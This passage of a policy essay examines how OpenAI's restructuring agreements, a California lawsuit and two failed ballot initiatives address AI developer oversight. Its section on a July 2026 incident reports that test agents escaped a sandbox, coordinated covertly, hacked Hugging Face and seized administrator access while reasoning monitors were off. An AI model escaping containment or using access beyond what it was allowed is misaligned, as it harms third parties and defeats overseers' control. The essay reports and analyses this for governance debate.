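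Two paragraphs deal with whether OpenAI is delivering on its mission. Paragraph 17 requires OpenAI Group to publish reports "at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission". This is much stricter than the Delaware statute, which requires only a biennial statement to stockholders, but the paragraph doesn't specify a measure of progress, an auditor or a publication date. Under paragraph 18, senior people from OpenAI Group must be available to meet the Attorney General's staff every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also give the office timely information about its operations and progress. The office is not required to reach a finding based on these meetings or this information.

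Paragraph 19 entitles the Attorney General to at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, a material cut in the rights of Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice gives the Attorney General time to object but does not itself grant a veto. The list does not mention the Foundation giving up its Class N shares, though that would probably count as a change of control.

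Under paragraph 20, the Attorney General may hire experts to review transactions that need notice, and the Foundation pays the reasonable cost. The memorandum does not oblige OpenAI to pay for other experts, such as an engineer to study a safety failure or an economist to test a claim in the annual report.

In return, under paragraph 22, the Attorney General agreed not to object to the restructuring. That promise rests on information from OpenAI and on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts. Paragraph 28 repeats that the Attorney General relied solely on OpenAI's statements and gave up no rights. If important information proved false, California could argue that its promise no longer held. Otherwise, neither side can end the memorandum without the other's consent, and the San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes. The memorandum sets no penalty for a missed report or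 a late appointment.

### What Delaware adds

Delaware's Statement of No Objection contains most of the same terms, including the mission-only rule, the SSC's powers and advance notice of significant governance changes. It has no equivalent of California's promises about headquarters. Its main contribution is legal, because the California memorandum expects the Foundation's directors to meet duties of loyalty and care that arise under Delaware law, which Jennings's office enforces. Having two separate agreements also makes it harder for OpenAI to quietly win a concession, because if one office relaxed a shared term, the other agreement would still bind the company to it.

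Jennings's office cared particularly about the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that includes a promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. According to Not For Private Gain, one of the office's lawyers called the Charter "one of the key concessions". OpenAI Group must publish the Charter and use its principles. But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and the coalition thinks it would need to be there to be legally binding.

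### The SSC and the Hugging Face incident

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. He said that the committee had formally asked for a delay to a model "two times", that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This deserves some weight because it was sworn testimony about specific events. But the testimony quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026) does not explain why the committee wanted the delays. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything very expensive.

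A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked another company. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment meant to have no internet access, but software agents running on the models found a way out. According to Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's technical report and press accounts, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They ran code on its servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. Other agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems.

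There were warnings before the attack. Agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible about a week afterwards, once Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests. Xinhua reports in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

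The incident exposed a weakness in oversight built around releases. No one had asked to release the most advanced of these models, so the SSC's best-known power, to halt a launch, did not apply. The committee also has authority over safety practices in model development, which includes testing. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the message board or the crash, or whether it had any role in deciding to restart the tests. OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee the company's investigation of the incident. Not For Private Gain thinks the attack was foreseeable and doubts that a committee of part-time directors with no known staff of its own could have supervised the tests properly.

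Paragraph 8 is also supposed to govern decisions like the one to resume testing on 7 July. If the directors never heard of that decision, the mission-only rule had no effect, because it binds directors and leaves engineers to follow company policy. The main policy is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe enough to release. By September 2026 OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, so it did not mention the restructured company or the SSC's power to halt a release. In May 2026 OpenAI also published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and California can penalise breaches of it under its AI safety law. An attorney general who asks whether OpenAI handled a risk properly therefore has to rely on standards that OpenAI writes and can revise.

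### California goes to court

Bonta announced an investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. On 16 November he sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and admitted to the office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

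OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading developers had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He has a point about the industry, since KPBS' *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems broke into places they should not have. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious of these in scope, sophistication and impact.

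Pusateri also listed the company's actions since July, including publishing detailed technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards, in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. It has also said that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Few companies have paused at all, though this pause lasted only about a week, from 25 September to 1 October, according to the state's complaint as described in Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted summary, *California sues OpenAI,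 alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law. Both apply to any business, whether or not a charity controls it. He may have had practical reasons for not bringing a charity claim. It would probably have required proof that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties, and the state says it cannot get the company's internal records. The Unfair Competition Law also provides civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, and Bonta also wants it to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take away any profits from the alleged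 violations.

Other states also acted without a restructuring agreement. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026), and a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

### The other promises after one year

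Paragraph 14 of the memorandum gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has spent his career in AI safety research. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published around the first anniversary, dismisses this as the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. This seems a little harsh given Christiano's background and the early appointment, but the memorandum required very little. Two directors cannot outvote nine, and David Vélez and Robin Vince, whom the Foundation added in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

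OpenAI does not appear to have published its first annual report on its mission by early December 2026. The coalition Not For Private Gain had found none in September and expected one soon, since the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. If the year runs from that date, the report is more than five weeks late. OpenAI could perhaps argue that paragraph 17 sets no date and that the report can follow the end of its financial year. Either way, the public has not seen the only document in the agreements that would describe the benefit OpenAI thinks it has delivered. The coalition had suggested eight topics for the report, most of them about how the Foundation uses its powers.

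In September, Not For Private Gain reviewed the 20 commitments one by one. Lawyers and advocates from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, which both campaign on AI safety, wrote the review. It rated five commitments as met and eight as "presumed" met, meaning that outsiders had seen no sign of a breach but could not confirm compliance. They did not know, for example, whether the quarterly meetings had taken place. The review listed suspected breaches of three commitments: the mission-only rule, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The other four were uncertain, only partly met or not yet due.

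The most concrete suspicion is about staff. The coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee OpenAI Group. The Foundation had hired people to run its grants, but it had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the PBC "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Under the restructuring agreements, however, a committee of the nonprofit must have the final say on safety.

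The reviewers disagree about whether OpenAI's mission has changed. The *OpenAI Report Card* accuses the company of quietly removing safety from the mission during the restructuring, because the word "safely" is missing from the statement in a recent tax filing. Not For Private Gain rates the promise to keep the mission unchanged as met. It has the stronger legal argument, because paragraph 3 refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not the one in the tax filing. The omission may still have consequences. Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety if neither mission explicitly mentions it. The agreements help somewhat, because paragraph 8 explicitly applies to safety decisions and the OpenAI Charter includes long-term safety among its principles.

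### Objections and replies

Critics argue that the attorneys general had leverage only because OpenAI needed them not to object. Before October 2025, the company changed its plans after talking to them. A year later, according to the complaint, it answered California's subpoenas with little more than material it had already published and some redacted messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Still, the attorney general's office had to subpoena a company that had already promised it timely information about its operations.

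Supporters can answer that OpenAI will need the attorneys general again. It reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and it would have to notify both offices if it changed the Class N shares to do so. California could also revisit its non-objection if it found that OpenAI had withheld material facts. In May 2026, after evidence emerged in the Musk trial, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta to reopen the deal (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). Undoing the restructuring would be extremely disruptive now that investors have relied on it, so the threat of reopening the deal is probably more useful for getting documents than for restoring the old structure.

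Charity law gives an attorney general no authority over a developer without a charity in its structure, such as Anthropic. Legislators could fill this gap by adding the attorney general to those who may sue over a public benefit corporation's public benefit. For OpenAI Group and Anthropic, Delaware's legislature would have to make this change.

A separate problem is that nothing about the frequency or content of the meetings under paragraph 18 is public. Confidentiality helps because a company will discuss an unreleased model or a security hole more freely if its rivals cannot read the minutes. Bonta said in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to a summary of a Politico story in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If so, his office had a private channel to the company,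 yet the public learned the figure of 80 incidents only when the state sued. The annual report was meant to be the public counterpart to these meetings, so its absence does more damage than a missed filing normally would.

The offices are also small for the task. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers below Bonta. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR told Congress many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. Checking whether such monitoring works takes specialist engineers. Delaware's attorney general hired outside experts in 2025, but they were bankers and lawyers for a financial transaction. Extending paragraph 20 to safety incidents and annual reports would be a simple improvement. Suitable experts exist, since four groups are now evaluating OpenAI's models from the inside, although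 so far OpenAI has chosen them.

Finally, both attorneys general are elected, and their states have large financial interests in this industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90 percent of the national total, and that half of it went to ventures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The memorandum reflects these interests. Its first paragraph keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California, and several of its recitals are about jobs and tax revenue, which are unrelated to humanity's benefit from AI.

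An official who wants to keep such a company in the state might go easy on it, and one who wants headlines might sue too readily. Within thirteen months, Bonta has both made OpenAI stay and sued it, so a critic could accuse him of either fault. The lawsuit at least shows that the state's economic interest did not make the company immune. Defenders of elected supervisors would add that voters can remove an attorney general who neglects the job but cannot remove OpenAI's directors. A successor could still let the memorandum lapse in practice by never enforcing it, because nobody outside the two states' offices has a clear right to do so.

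Under charity law, an attorney general can ask a court whether directors were disloyal or careless, or whether OpenAI broke a specific promise. More staff and more determined officials would not change that. The memorandum does not specify how much benefit would be enough, or for whom, so OpenAI could keep all its promises in a year when it did very little for humanity.

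## The view that a state commission should approve benefit plans

OpenAI's agreements leave open how much benefit is enough, and supporters of a state commission want a permanent body of experts to decide. The commission would determine what a developer's stated public benefit requires in practice, and the developer would need its approval for a plan to deliver that benefit.

Supporters also argue that a commission with statutory powers could demand a plan from OpenAI or Anthropic in any year, without waiting, as the attorneys general did, for a company to need its consent.

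A commission could also work in public, whereas the Attorney General's staff hold their quarterly meetings with OpenAI in private. If it published its standards and reasons, outsiders could see what the state had asked of a company and whether the company had done it. Its decisions would gradually supply the precedents that judges now lack on the long-term benefit of humanity, although the first companies to appear before it would have none to rely on. It could also employ a permanent staff of engineers and economists and charge the companies for them.

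On 1 December 2025 two Californians separately filed ballot initiatives along these lines. Neither reached the voters, but the drafts show what such a commission might do and where it might go wrong.

### What Initiative 25-0033 would have created

In California, citizens can propose a statute by petition and put it to a statewide vote. Alexander Oldham, who lives in Point Richmond, filed Initiative 25-0033 as the "California Public Benefit AI Accountability Act", according to the news site ArcaMax. The California Legislative Analyst's Office, which estimates what proposed initiatives would cost the state, gives the fullest official account of the initiative.

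The measure would have set up a California Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission, an independent seven-member body within the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs. The department would have used the commission's powers until the members were ready to work. The commission would have regulated a narrow group of large AI companies that spent more than set amounts on computing, had sufficient ties to California, and had public benefit or nonprofit status.

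Each of these companies would have had to submit a public benefit plan explaining how it would meet its commitments to the public or to humanity, keep its systems safe and under human oversight, and deal with concentrations of power. The official summary, the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Public Benefit Corporations and Nonprofits Engaged in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), also lists a duty to help workers displaced by AI. California's frontier AI law, by contrast, does not require developers to show any benefit.

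The most unusual feature was a yearly public competition, in which the commission would have invited anyone to propose better ways of meeting the same aims and judged the companies' plans against those proposals. This is a sensible response to the objection that a commission would know far less than the company's directors. A commission that sees only the company's plan can hardly tell whether a better one was possible. If a university group shows that the company could do twice as much for the same money, the company has to explain why it will not.

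The competition could also be misleading, because entrants could promise almost anything without having to carry it out. It is unclear whether a company would have had to adopt a winning proposal or only respond to it.

Under Initiative 25-0033, the commission's strongest power would have been to refuse companies permission to substantially expand the capabilities of their AI systems. The 2025 agreements, by contrast, leave such decisions inside OpenAI.

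The commission could also have audited and investigated the companies, overseen some of their governance practices and major financial transactions, and issued binding directives and emergency orders. A broad group of individuals could have sued over violations and collected damages within a fixed range. Neither Delaware's PBC law nor California's benefit corporation law gives outsiders a similar right to sue.

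### Approved plans and proven results

The commission would have made its central decision before the company acted, so it would have judged the company's intentions. Suppose a developer promises free medical software to 500 rural clinics and the commission approves the plan. A year later, all 500 clinics have the software, but their patients are no healthier. The company has carried out its plan without producing the benefit that justified it.

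An auditor could easily confirm that the clinics had received the software. Finding out whether patients benefited would require comparing these clinics with similar ones that did not have it. Nothing in the Legislative Analyst's account requires the commission to make such a comparison.

Neither official account mentions certifying that a company had delivered its benefit. The commission would have approved plans and punished violations, and whether it also certified results would have depended on the regulations it wrote. The Attorney General's summary lists a duty on companies to "demonstrate their public benefit", which the commission might have turned into a test of results. The yearly competition would also have given it a regular chance to look back at the previous plan.

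### The levy and the penalties

The commission would have charged each company 1 to 2 percent of its gross revenue in California every year. The Legislative Analyst describes the penalties as a percentage of annual gross revenue, without limiting it to California, starting at 5 percent for an initial violation and rising to as much as 100 percent if the company did not correct it.

The difference matters a great deal for an invented company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $5 billion of it from California:

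| Charge or penalty | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Annual levy | 1 to 2 percent of $5 billion | $50 million to $100 million |
| First violation | 5 percent of $50 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Violation left uncorrected for long enough | Up to 100 percent of $50 billion | Up to $50 billion |
| Executive who knowingly broke the rules | Fixed maximum per violation | Up to $10 million |

If a court limited the penalties to California revenue too, the first violation would cost $250 million, which is still at least two and a half years' worth of the levy.

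The Legislative Analyst expected the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, plus perhaps as much again from the general budget to get started. The levy on this one company could cover most or all of the running costs. Two such companies would pay between $100 million and $200 million, several times the budget of a commission costing $40 million a year. The money would not be wasted if the commission hired enough engineers to test the companies' claims. But a charge tied to sales would rise with the industry's revenue, even if the work of supervision grew more slowly.

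The measure would also have made wilful misconduct, such as expanding an AI system without permission or obstructing an investigation, a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $10 million or twice the financial gain. An executive who disagreed with the commission about what counted as an expansion would therefore have had strong reasons to seek permission first.

### Which companies the measure covered

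The commission might not have had authority over any leading developer. The Attorney General's summary, which signature gatherers would have had to show to voters, defines the regulated companies as those "incorporated as 'public benefit corporations' or nonprofits under California law". OpenAI's two entities and Anthropic are all incorporated in Delaware, and in California's statutes a "public benefit corporation" is a charity.

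"Under California law" could also be read more generously, as describing only the nonprofits. That would cover OpenAI Group and Anthropic, which are for-profit PBCs, but not the OpenAI Foundation. The Legislative Analyst's version, which depends on a company's status and its California ties, seems broad enough for all three. The California newsroom CalMatters understood the measure as aimed at nonprofits that become for-profit companies. That reading would seem to leave out Anthropic, which has never been a nonprofit.

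| Reading | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Group | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General's summary, taken literally | No | No | No |
| The same summary, with "under California law" limiting only nonprofits | No | Yes | Yes |
| Legislative Analyst | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| CalMatters | Yes | Yes | No |

A court would have started with the measure's definitions, but the official summary could have influenced how it resolved any ambiguity. A company facing a $2.5 billion penalty would have raised the point. Even with clear wording, the measure would have faced the limits on a state's power over companies chartered in another state.

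Oldham wrote the definition differently in a sister measure on AI safety and displaced workers, which he filed the same day. In its January text, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) covered large developers that had their main research site in California or at least 100 people there working on the most advanced AI. That test does not depend on corporate form or state of incorporation, so OpenAI and Anthropic could not have avoided it by citing their Delaware charters.

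### The rival measure

Poornima Ramarao filed the other initiative on public benefit, with the support of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). Her son, Suchir Balaji, was a former OpenAI employee who had accused the company of misusing copyrighted data and died in November 2024. CANI wanted to target AI companies with charitable origins, so its measure would not have covered Anthropic, and OpenAI was the obvious target.

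The first version of the proposal, described in Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*, would have created an oversight board for research charities with more than $1 billion in assets. The board could have reversed a charity's conversion into a for-profit organisation, including any conversion since 1 January 2024, which would have covered OpenAI's restructuring. A "charitable encumbrance" would also have attached to everything the charity held, developed or transferred, requiring any later holder of the technology to use it for the original charitable purpose.

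An amended text, the *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act* (Ramarao, 2026), replaced this version in January 2026 and no longer gave the board power to reverse conversions. A court could still undo transactions that violated the new law, but OpenAI had restructured before any such law existed. The lasting restriction on assets remained in a different form. Once property counted as a charitable asset, it would have kept that status until the board or a court released it, or the charity distributed it with official approval.

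The amended measure came closer to certification than Oldham's. Every covered organisation would have needed a yearly Mission Compliance Certification from a seven-member California Charitable Trust Oversight Board. The process had several steps:

1. The board examines the organisation's public commitments, including its charter, its statements to donors and its agreements with the Attorney General.
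2. Anyone may propose what those commitments require and how to measure compliance. The organisation may submit its own proposals and answer other people's.
3. The board chooses or combines proposals, weighing their faithfulness to the commitments, effectiveness, measurability and feasibility among other criteria. If the organisation's proposal is about as good as the best alternative, the board must adopt it.
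4. The board explains its choice in writing, including why it turned down the alternatives.
5. Each year the board decides whether the organisation is in "substantial compliance" with the standards and with the rest of the law.

An organisation could not reject a standard as infeasible merely because it would reduce profits. Under this rule, the board could have used the rural clinics in the earlier example to test results by adopting a benchmark for patients' health. It could also have chosen a benchmark for the number of clinics connected, so the certificate's value would have depended on which benchmarks the board adopted.

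The measure would also have changed OpenAI's existing obligations. Breaching any agreement with the Attorney General over a conversion would have violated state law and carried a penalty of up to $5 million, even for a missed report, for which OpenAI now faces no penalty. Any California resident could have sued, as could anyone who stood to gain if the organisation kept its commitments. Because OpenAI promises to benefit humanity, the second group would have included everyone alive. A successful plaintiff would have kept 25 to 50 percent of the penalty, up to $2.5 million for a single breach of the memorandum.

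The rules for directors would have been more disruptive. They required at least three-quarters of a controlling nonprofit's directors to be independent, and no one counted as independent until three years after leaving the for-profit company's board. For the OpenAI Foundation, that meant nine of its eleven directors. Nine of the eleven now sit on both boards, and at most two of them could have stayed on the foundation's board, and only by leaving the company's.

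Ramarao's text seems to allow one independent director to serve on both boards, but its definition of independence excludes anyone who does, so nobody could have used the exception. This error is smaller than the confusion over which companies Oldham's measure covered, but a company's lawyers would have found it quickly.

The measure would also have let the board review expansions of AI capability. Its regulations had to count both training and releasing a significantly more capable system as expansions. Reviewing training might have made a difference before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which came from models that OpenAI was still testing. The board would normally have had 90 days to decide, a long wait for a developer that releases a new model every few months, although the measure provided for faster procedures for companies that followed the rules.

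### How both measures ended

The Attorney General cleared the two measures to collect signatures on 4 February 2026. Each needed 546,651. The California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026) gave Oldham until 3 August to submit his, but the state had to verify a measure's signatures by 25 June for it to appear on the November 2026 ballot. For petitions that would be checked by random sample, the state recommended submitting them by 17 April, about ten weeks after the measures were cleared.

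Campaigns in California spent an average of $15.08 for each required signature in 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*. At that rate, gathering signatures for either measure would have cost about $8.2 million.

Oldham had no such campaign. He had worked for years in his family's small boat-chartering business. In a Politico interview, summarised by the San Francisco news site SFist, he said he had no experience of politics and only wanted to draw attention to the lack of accountability in AI. He said he wrote the proposals himself, without lawyers or consultants, and used chatbots for help with the legal details.

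OpenAI looked into Oldham's background and found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic. His mother was also a friend and past investor of Guy Ravine, an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case against OpenAI. The company complained to the Fair Political Practices Commission, California's political ethics agency, and asked it to investigate Oldham's connections to the industry. OpenAI also raised questions about his links with the Coalition, which had filed its own measure on the same day.

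Oldham called his stepsister's job "a pure coincidence". He said they had not been close since his stepfather died 20 years earlier, that he had met Ravine only a few times about a decade ago, and that he had never heard of the Coalition. Anthropic denied any association with the measures, said it opposed them, and objected to what it saw as a personal attack on an employee.

The connections OpenAI found were real, and a company can reasonably ask who is behind a proposal to regulate it. But a family tie does not show that anyone paid Oldham or wrote the text for him. Anthropic also had little reason to sponsor a levy it might have had to pay itself, although CalMatters read the levy as applying only to OpenAI.

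Oldham then gave up both of his measures, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". In *Withdrawal of 2010, Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Joan Hackeling notified county officials on 26 February that Oldham had withdrawn Initiative 25-0033. Hackeling gave the same notice for the sister measure in *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection* (2026).

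*AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) explains that about a decade ago California's legislature began letting backers withdraw an initiative so that they could trade it for a compromise law. Oldham got nothing in exchange for withdrawing. The advocacy group Common Sense Media did better that winter, when OpenAI agreed to merge their competing initiatives on children and chatbots. Common Sense had an organisation and a public campaign behind its proposal, which gave OpenAI a reason to bargain.

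The Coalition kept going for longer. Its website had carried an open letter asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and other rich people for money. *Failure of 2009, Related to Charitable Assets* (Hackeling, 2026) notified county officials on 14 August that the petition had failed because it had too few signatures.

Most California initiatives never reach the ballot. Klaus and colleagues count 2,152 proposed since the system began in 1911, of which 19 percent reached the ballot. Voters passed 35 percent of those, or about one in fifteen of all initiatives proposed. The two failed initiatives therefore provide little evidence about whether voters would support a commission, since neither reached the ballot.

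### Capture, discretion and excessive penalties

A commission that depends on an industry for money and expertise may adopt the industry's views, a problem political scientists call regulatory capture. The risk is particularly worrying with AI developers because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. Oldham's levy would have increased the commission's revenue whenever the companies' California sales rose, and most of those sales would have come from the same systems whose expansion the commission was supposed to approve or refuse.

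Ramarao's amended text contains serious protections. A nine-member committee, with places for academics, specialists in technology safety and experts in nonprofit law, would have kept a public list of at least 30 qualified candidates. Five elected state officials would have appointed the board, giving primary consideration to candidates on the list. Board members could not have had significant financial ties to a covered company or its main business partners, and could not have taken a job with a covered company for three years after leaving. Officials could have removed them only for cause, and disagreement over policy would not have counted as cause.

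These strict rules prevent conflicts of interest but also shrink an already small pool of experts. The ban on financial ties covers any ownership of shares in a covered company's significant investors or suppliers. A computer scientist who owned a little Microsoft stock might have had to sell it, since Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

The rules would also have done little about political pressure, because the Governor and the Attorney General would have appointed four of the seven members. Technology companies can spend heavily on California politics. CalMatters reports that Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart spent $200 million on one successful ballot measure in 2020.

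A commission can also favour a company's critics. The Coalition's first draft reserved three board seats for people who had written or represented proposals on how the organisations should fulfil their missions, so they could have voted on standards they had proposed themselves. Ramarao was right to drop this arrangement from the amended version.

The objection about discretion is harder to answer. Someone has to decide what it means to benefit humanity, and a commission that can block new models would have far more power to impose its answer than a judge reviewing a board's decision. The amended measure's definition of "safety and security" includes jobs, the distribution of wealth, privacy, discrimination, the environment and any other consideration necessary to the mission. The measure's standards had to be reasonably necessary to fulfil the organisation's own commitments, but a promise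 to benefit humanity could justify almost any standard. The board could even have refused to let a fully certified company expand its technology because the expansion "would not be in the public interest".

Supporters can point out that directors of a PBC have just as much discretion and use it in private. The board needed five of its seven votes to adopt a standard, and courts could have reviewed its decisions, using their own judgment on questions of law. The sister measure limited officials further by requiring its commission to use "objective, measurable criteria" to decide which AI systems were dangerous enough to regulate, and to publish its tests before applying them to any company. Such criteria are easier to write for dangers than for benefits, because a regulator can set a threshold for hacking ability without deciding what a good society looks like.

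The size of the penalties is a simpler problem. The invented company's first penalty of $2.5 billion would be more than 6,000 times the $400,000 that OpenAI and its nonprofit might owe for 80 violations in California's lawsuit. The Legislative Analyst's Office puts the maximum fines under the sister measure at 20 percent of California revenue, or $1 billion for the same company. Ramarao's ordinary fines had a cap of $20 million per violation.

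A large penalty can still be justified. If three months of extra tests would cost a company $5 billion in sales, a fine of $2.5 billion might not persuade it to wait for approval. The weakness of Oldham's scale is that, as the Legislative Analyst describes it, it starts at 5 percent for every initial violation, from an unauthorised new model to, presumably, a late plan. A commission that must choose between a ruinous penalty and none may often choose none. The US Constitution also prohibits excessive fines, so a court might have refused to enforce the larger ones.

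One provision of Ramarao's measure had a similar problem. If an organisation lost its certificate and did not regain it within a year, it would have owed a "recapture fee" of at least the market value of its charitable assets. For OpenAI, those assets would have included the Foundation's stake in the company. The fee probably could not have applied to OpenAI, because it depended on a promise to pay that the 2025 memorandum does not contain. The Legislative Analyst's Office also warned in *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026) that state or federal constitutional law might bar some of the measure's provisions.

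Finally, Oldham's measure would have given companies a strong reason to drop the public purpose that made them subject to it, as defenders of directors' discretion warn. The hypothetical company could have tried to save $50 million to $100 million a year, and avoid the threat of a $2.5 billion penalty, by asking its stockholders to remove the public benefit from its charter.

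## The view that the law should govern conduct, whatever the company's form

A duty that depends on a company's charter ends when the company amends the charter. Critics of charter-based oversight would therefore apply the same rules to every developer of powerful AI and judge each one by what it does.

An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network does the same damage whether a charity, a PBC or an ordinary corporation built it. Systems built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all broken into computer networks without authorization. But an official with power only over companies that promise a public benefit could not have investigated Meta, which is an ordinary corporation.

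Charter-based oversight also penalizes companies for promising a public benefit. A levy like the one Oldham proposed would apply to a developer whose charter promises to benefit humanity, but not to a rival that sells a similar model without making that promise. An existing company could avoid the levy by deleting the promise, and the founder of a new company could avoid it by leaving the promise out.

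The charter may also be the wrong target because PBC status mainly protects directors from shareholders, who can sue, campaign or vote them out. *Developments in the Law*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, asks whether AI companies have been "solving for the wrong variable", because other groups around a private technology company may threaten its mission more than its shareholders do. For example, OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal power to fire Sam Altman and did so in November 2023, but he returned within days, without a shareholder lawsuit, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

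### Companies that left the form or avoided it

xAI is the clearest case of an AI developer giving up benefit corporation status. Elon Musk set up the company in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to the *Filing History* (2023) on SilverFlume, the state's business portal. It was a benefit corporation whose stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", according to The Decoder. Nevada law required more of it than Delaware requires of a PBC. Every year an outsider had to assess whether xAI was keeping its commitment, and the company had to publish a report on its public impact.

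xAI kept this status for fourteen months at most. CNBC reported in August 2025 that Nevada's records showed the company had ended it by 9 May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its own public purpose. The change attracted so little notice that a year later Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen to be PBCs.

It is unclear why xAI left. The yearly outside assessment is an obvious possible reason, but xAI was also raising money on a large scale, and some investors dislike the form.

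A Delaware PBC can easily give up its status too. It can become a traditional corporation with the approval of its board and the holders of a majority of its stock, according to a Cooley GO guide. A PBC can also keep its status but abandon its social goals in practice when investors press it to, according to *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024) from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. However, Delaware lets companies write stronger commitments into their charters. OpenAI Group accepted one in 2025, when it agreed not to change its mission without the OpenAI Foundation's approval.

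Allbirds, a shoe company once worth more than $4 billion, dropped its public benefit promise as it moved into AI. By April 2026 its market value had fallen to around $20 million. It announced $50 million in financing to rent out computing power under the name NewBird AI, and it asked shareholders to let it remove references to its "environmental conservation public benefit", Fortune (2026) reports. The company explained that its new business would be less focused on that benefit, according to Intelligize's *Allbirds Does Some Sole Searching*. That reason is candid, and no regulator was pressing Allbirds, so its exit is poor evidence that oversight drives companies away. The case shows how weakly a charter binds a company whose business has changed.

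Etsy provides better evidence that companies may promise less when the requirements are heavier. B Lab, the private certifier, required the online marketplace to become a PBC if it wanted to keep its B Corp certificate as a listed company. At the time, Delaware required approval from holders of more than two-thirds of the stock for the conversion. Mondaq recounts that Etsy's chief executive called conversion "a complicated and untested process" and that the company gave up the certificate instead. Delaware has since lowered the threshold to a majority, so a company in Etsy's position would now find it easier to convert. Still, B Lab made its certificate harder to keep and lost a company it had certified, as critics of state certification would predict.

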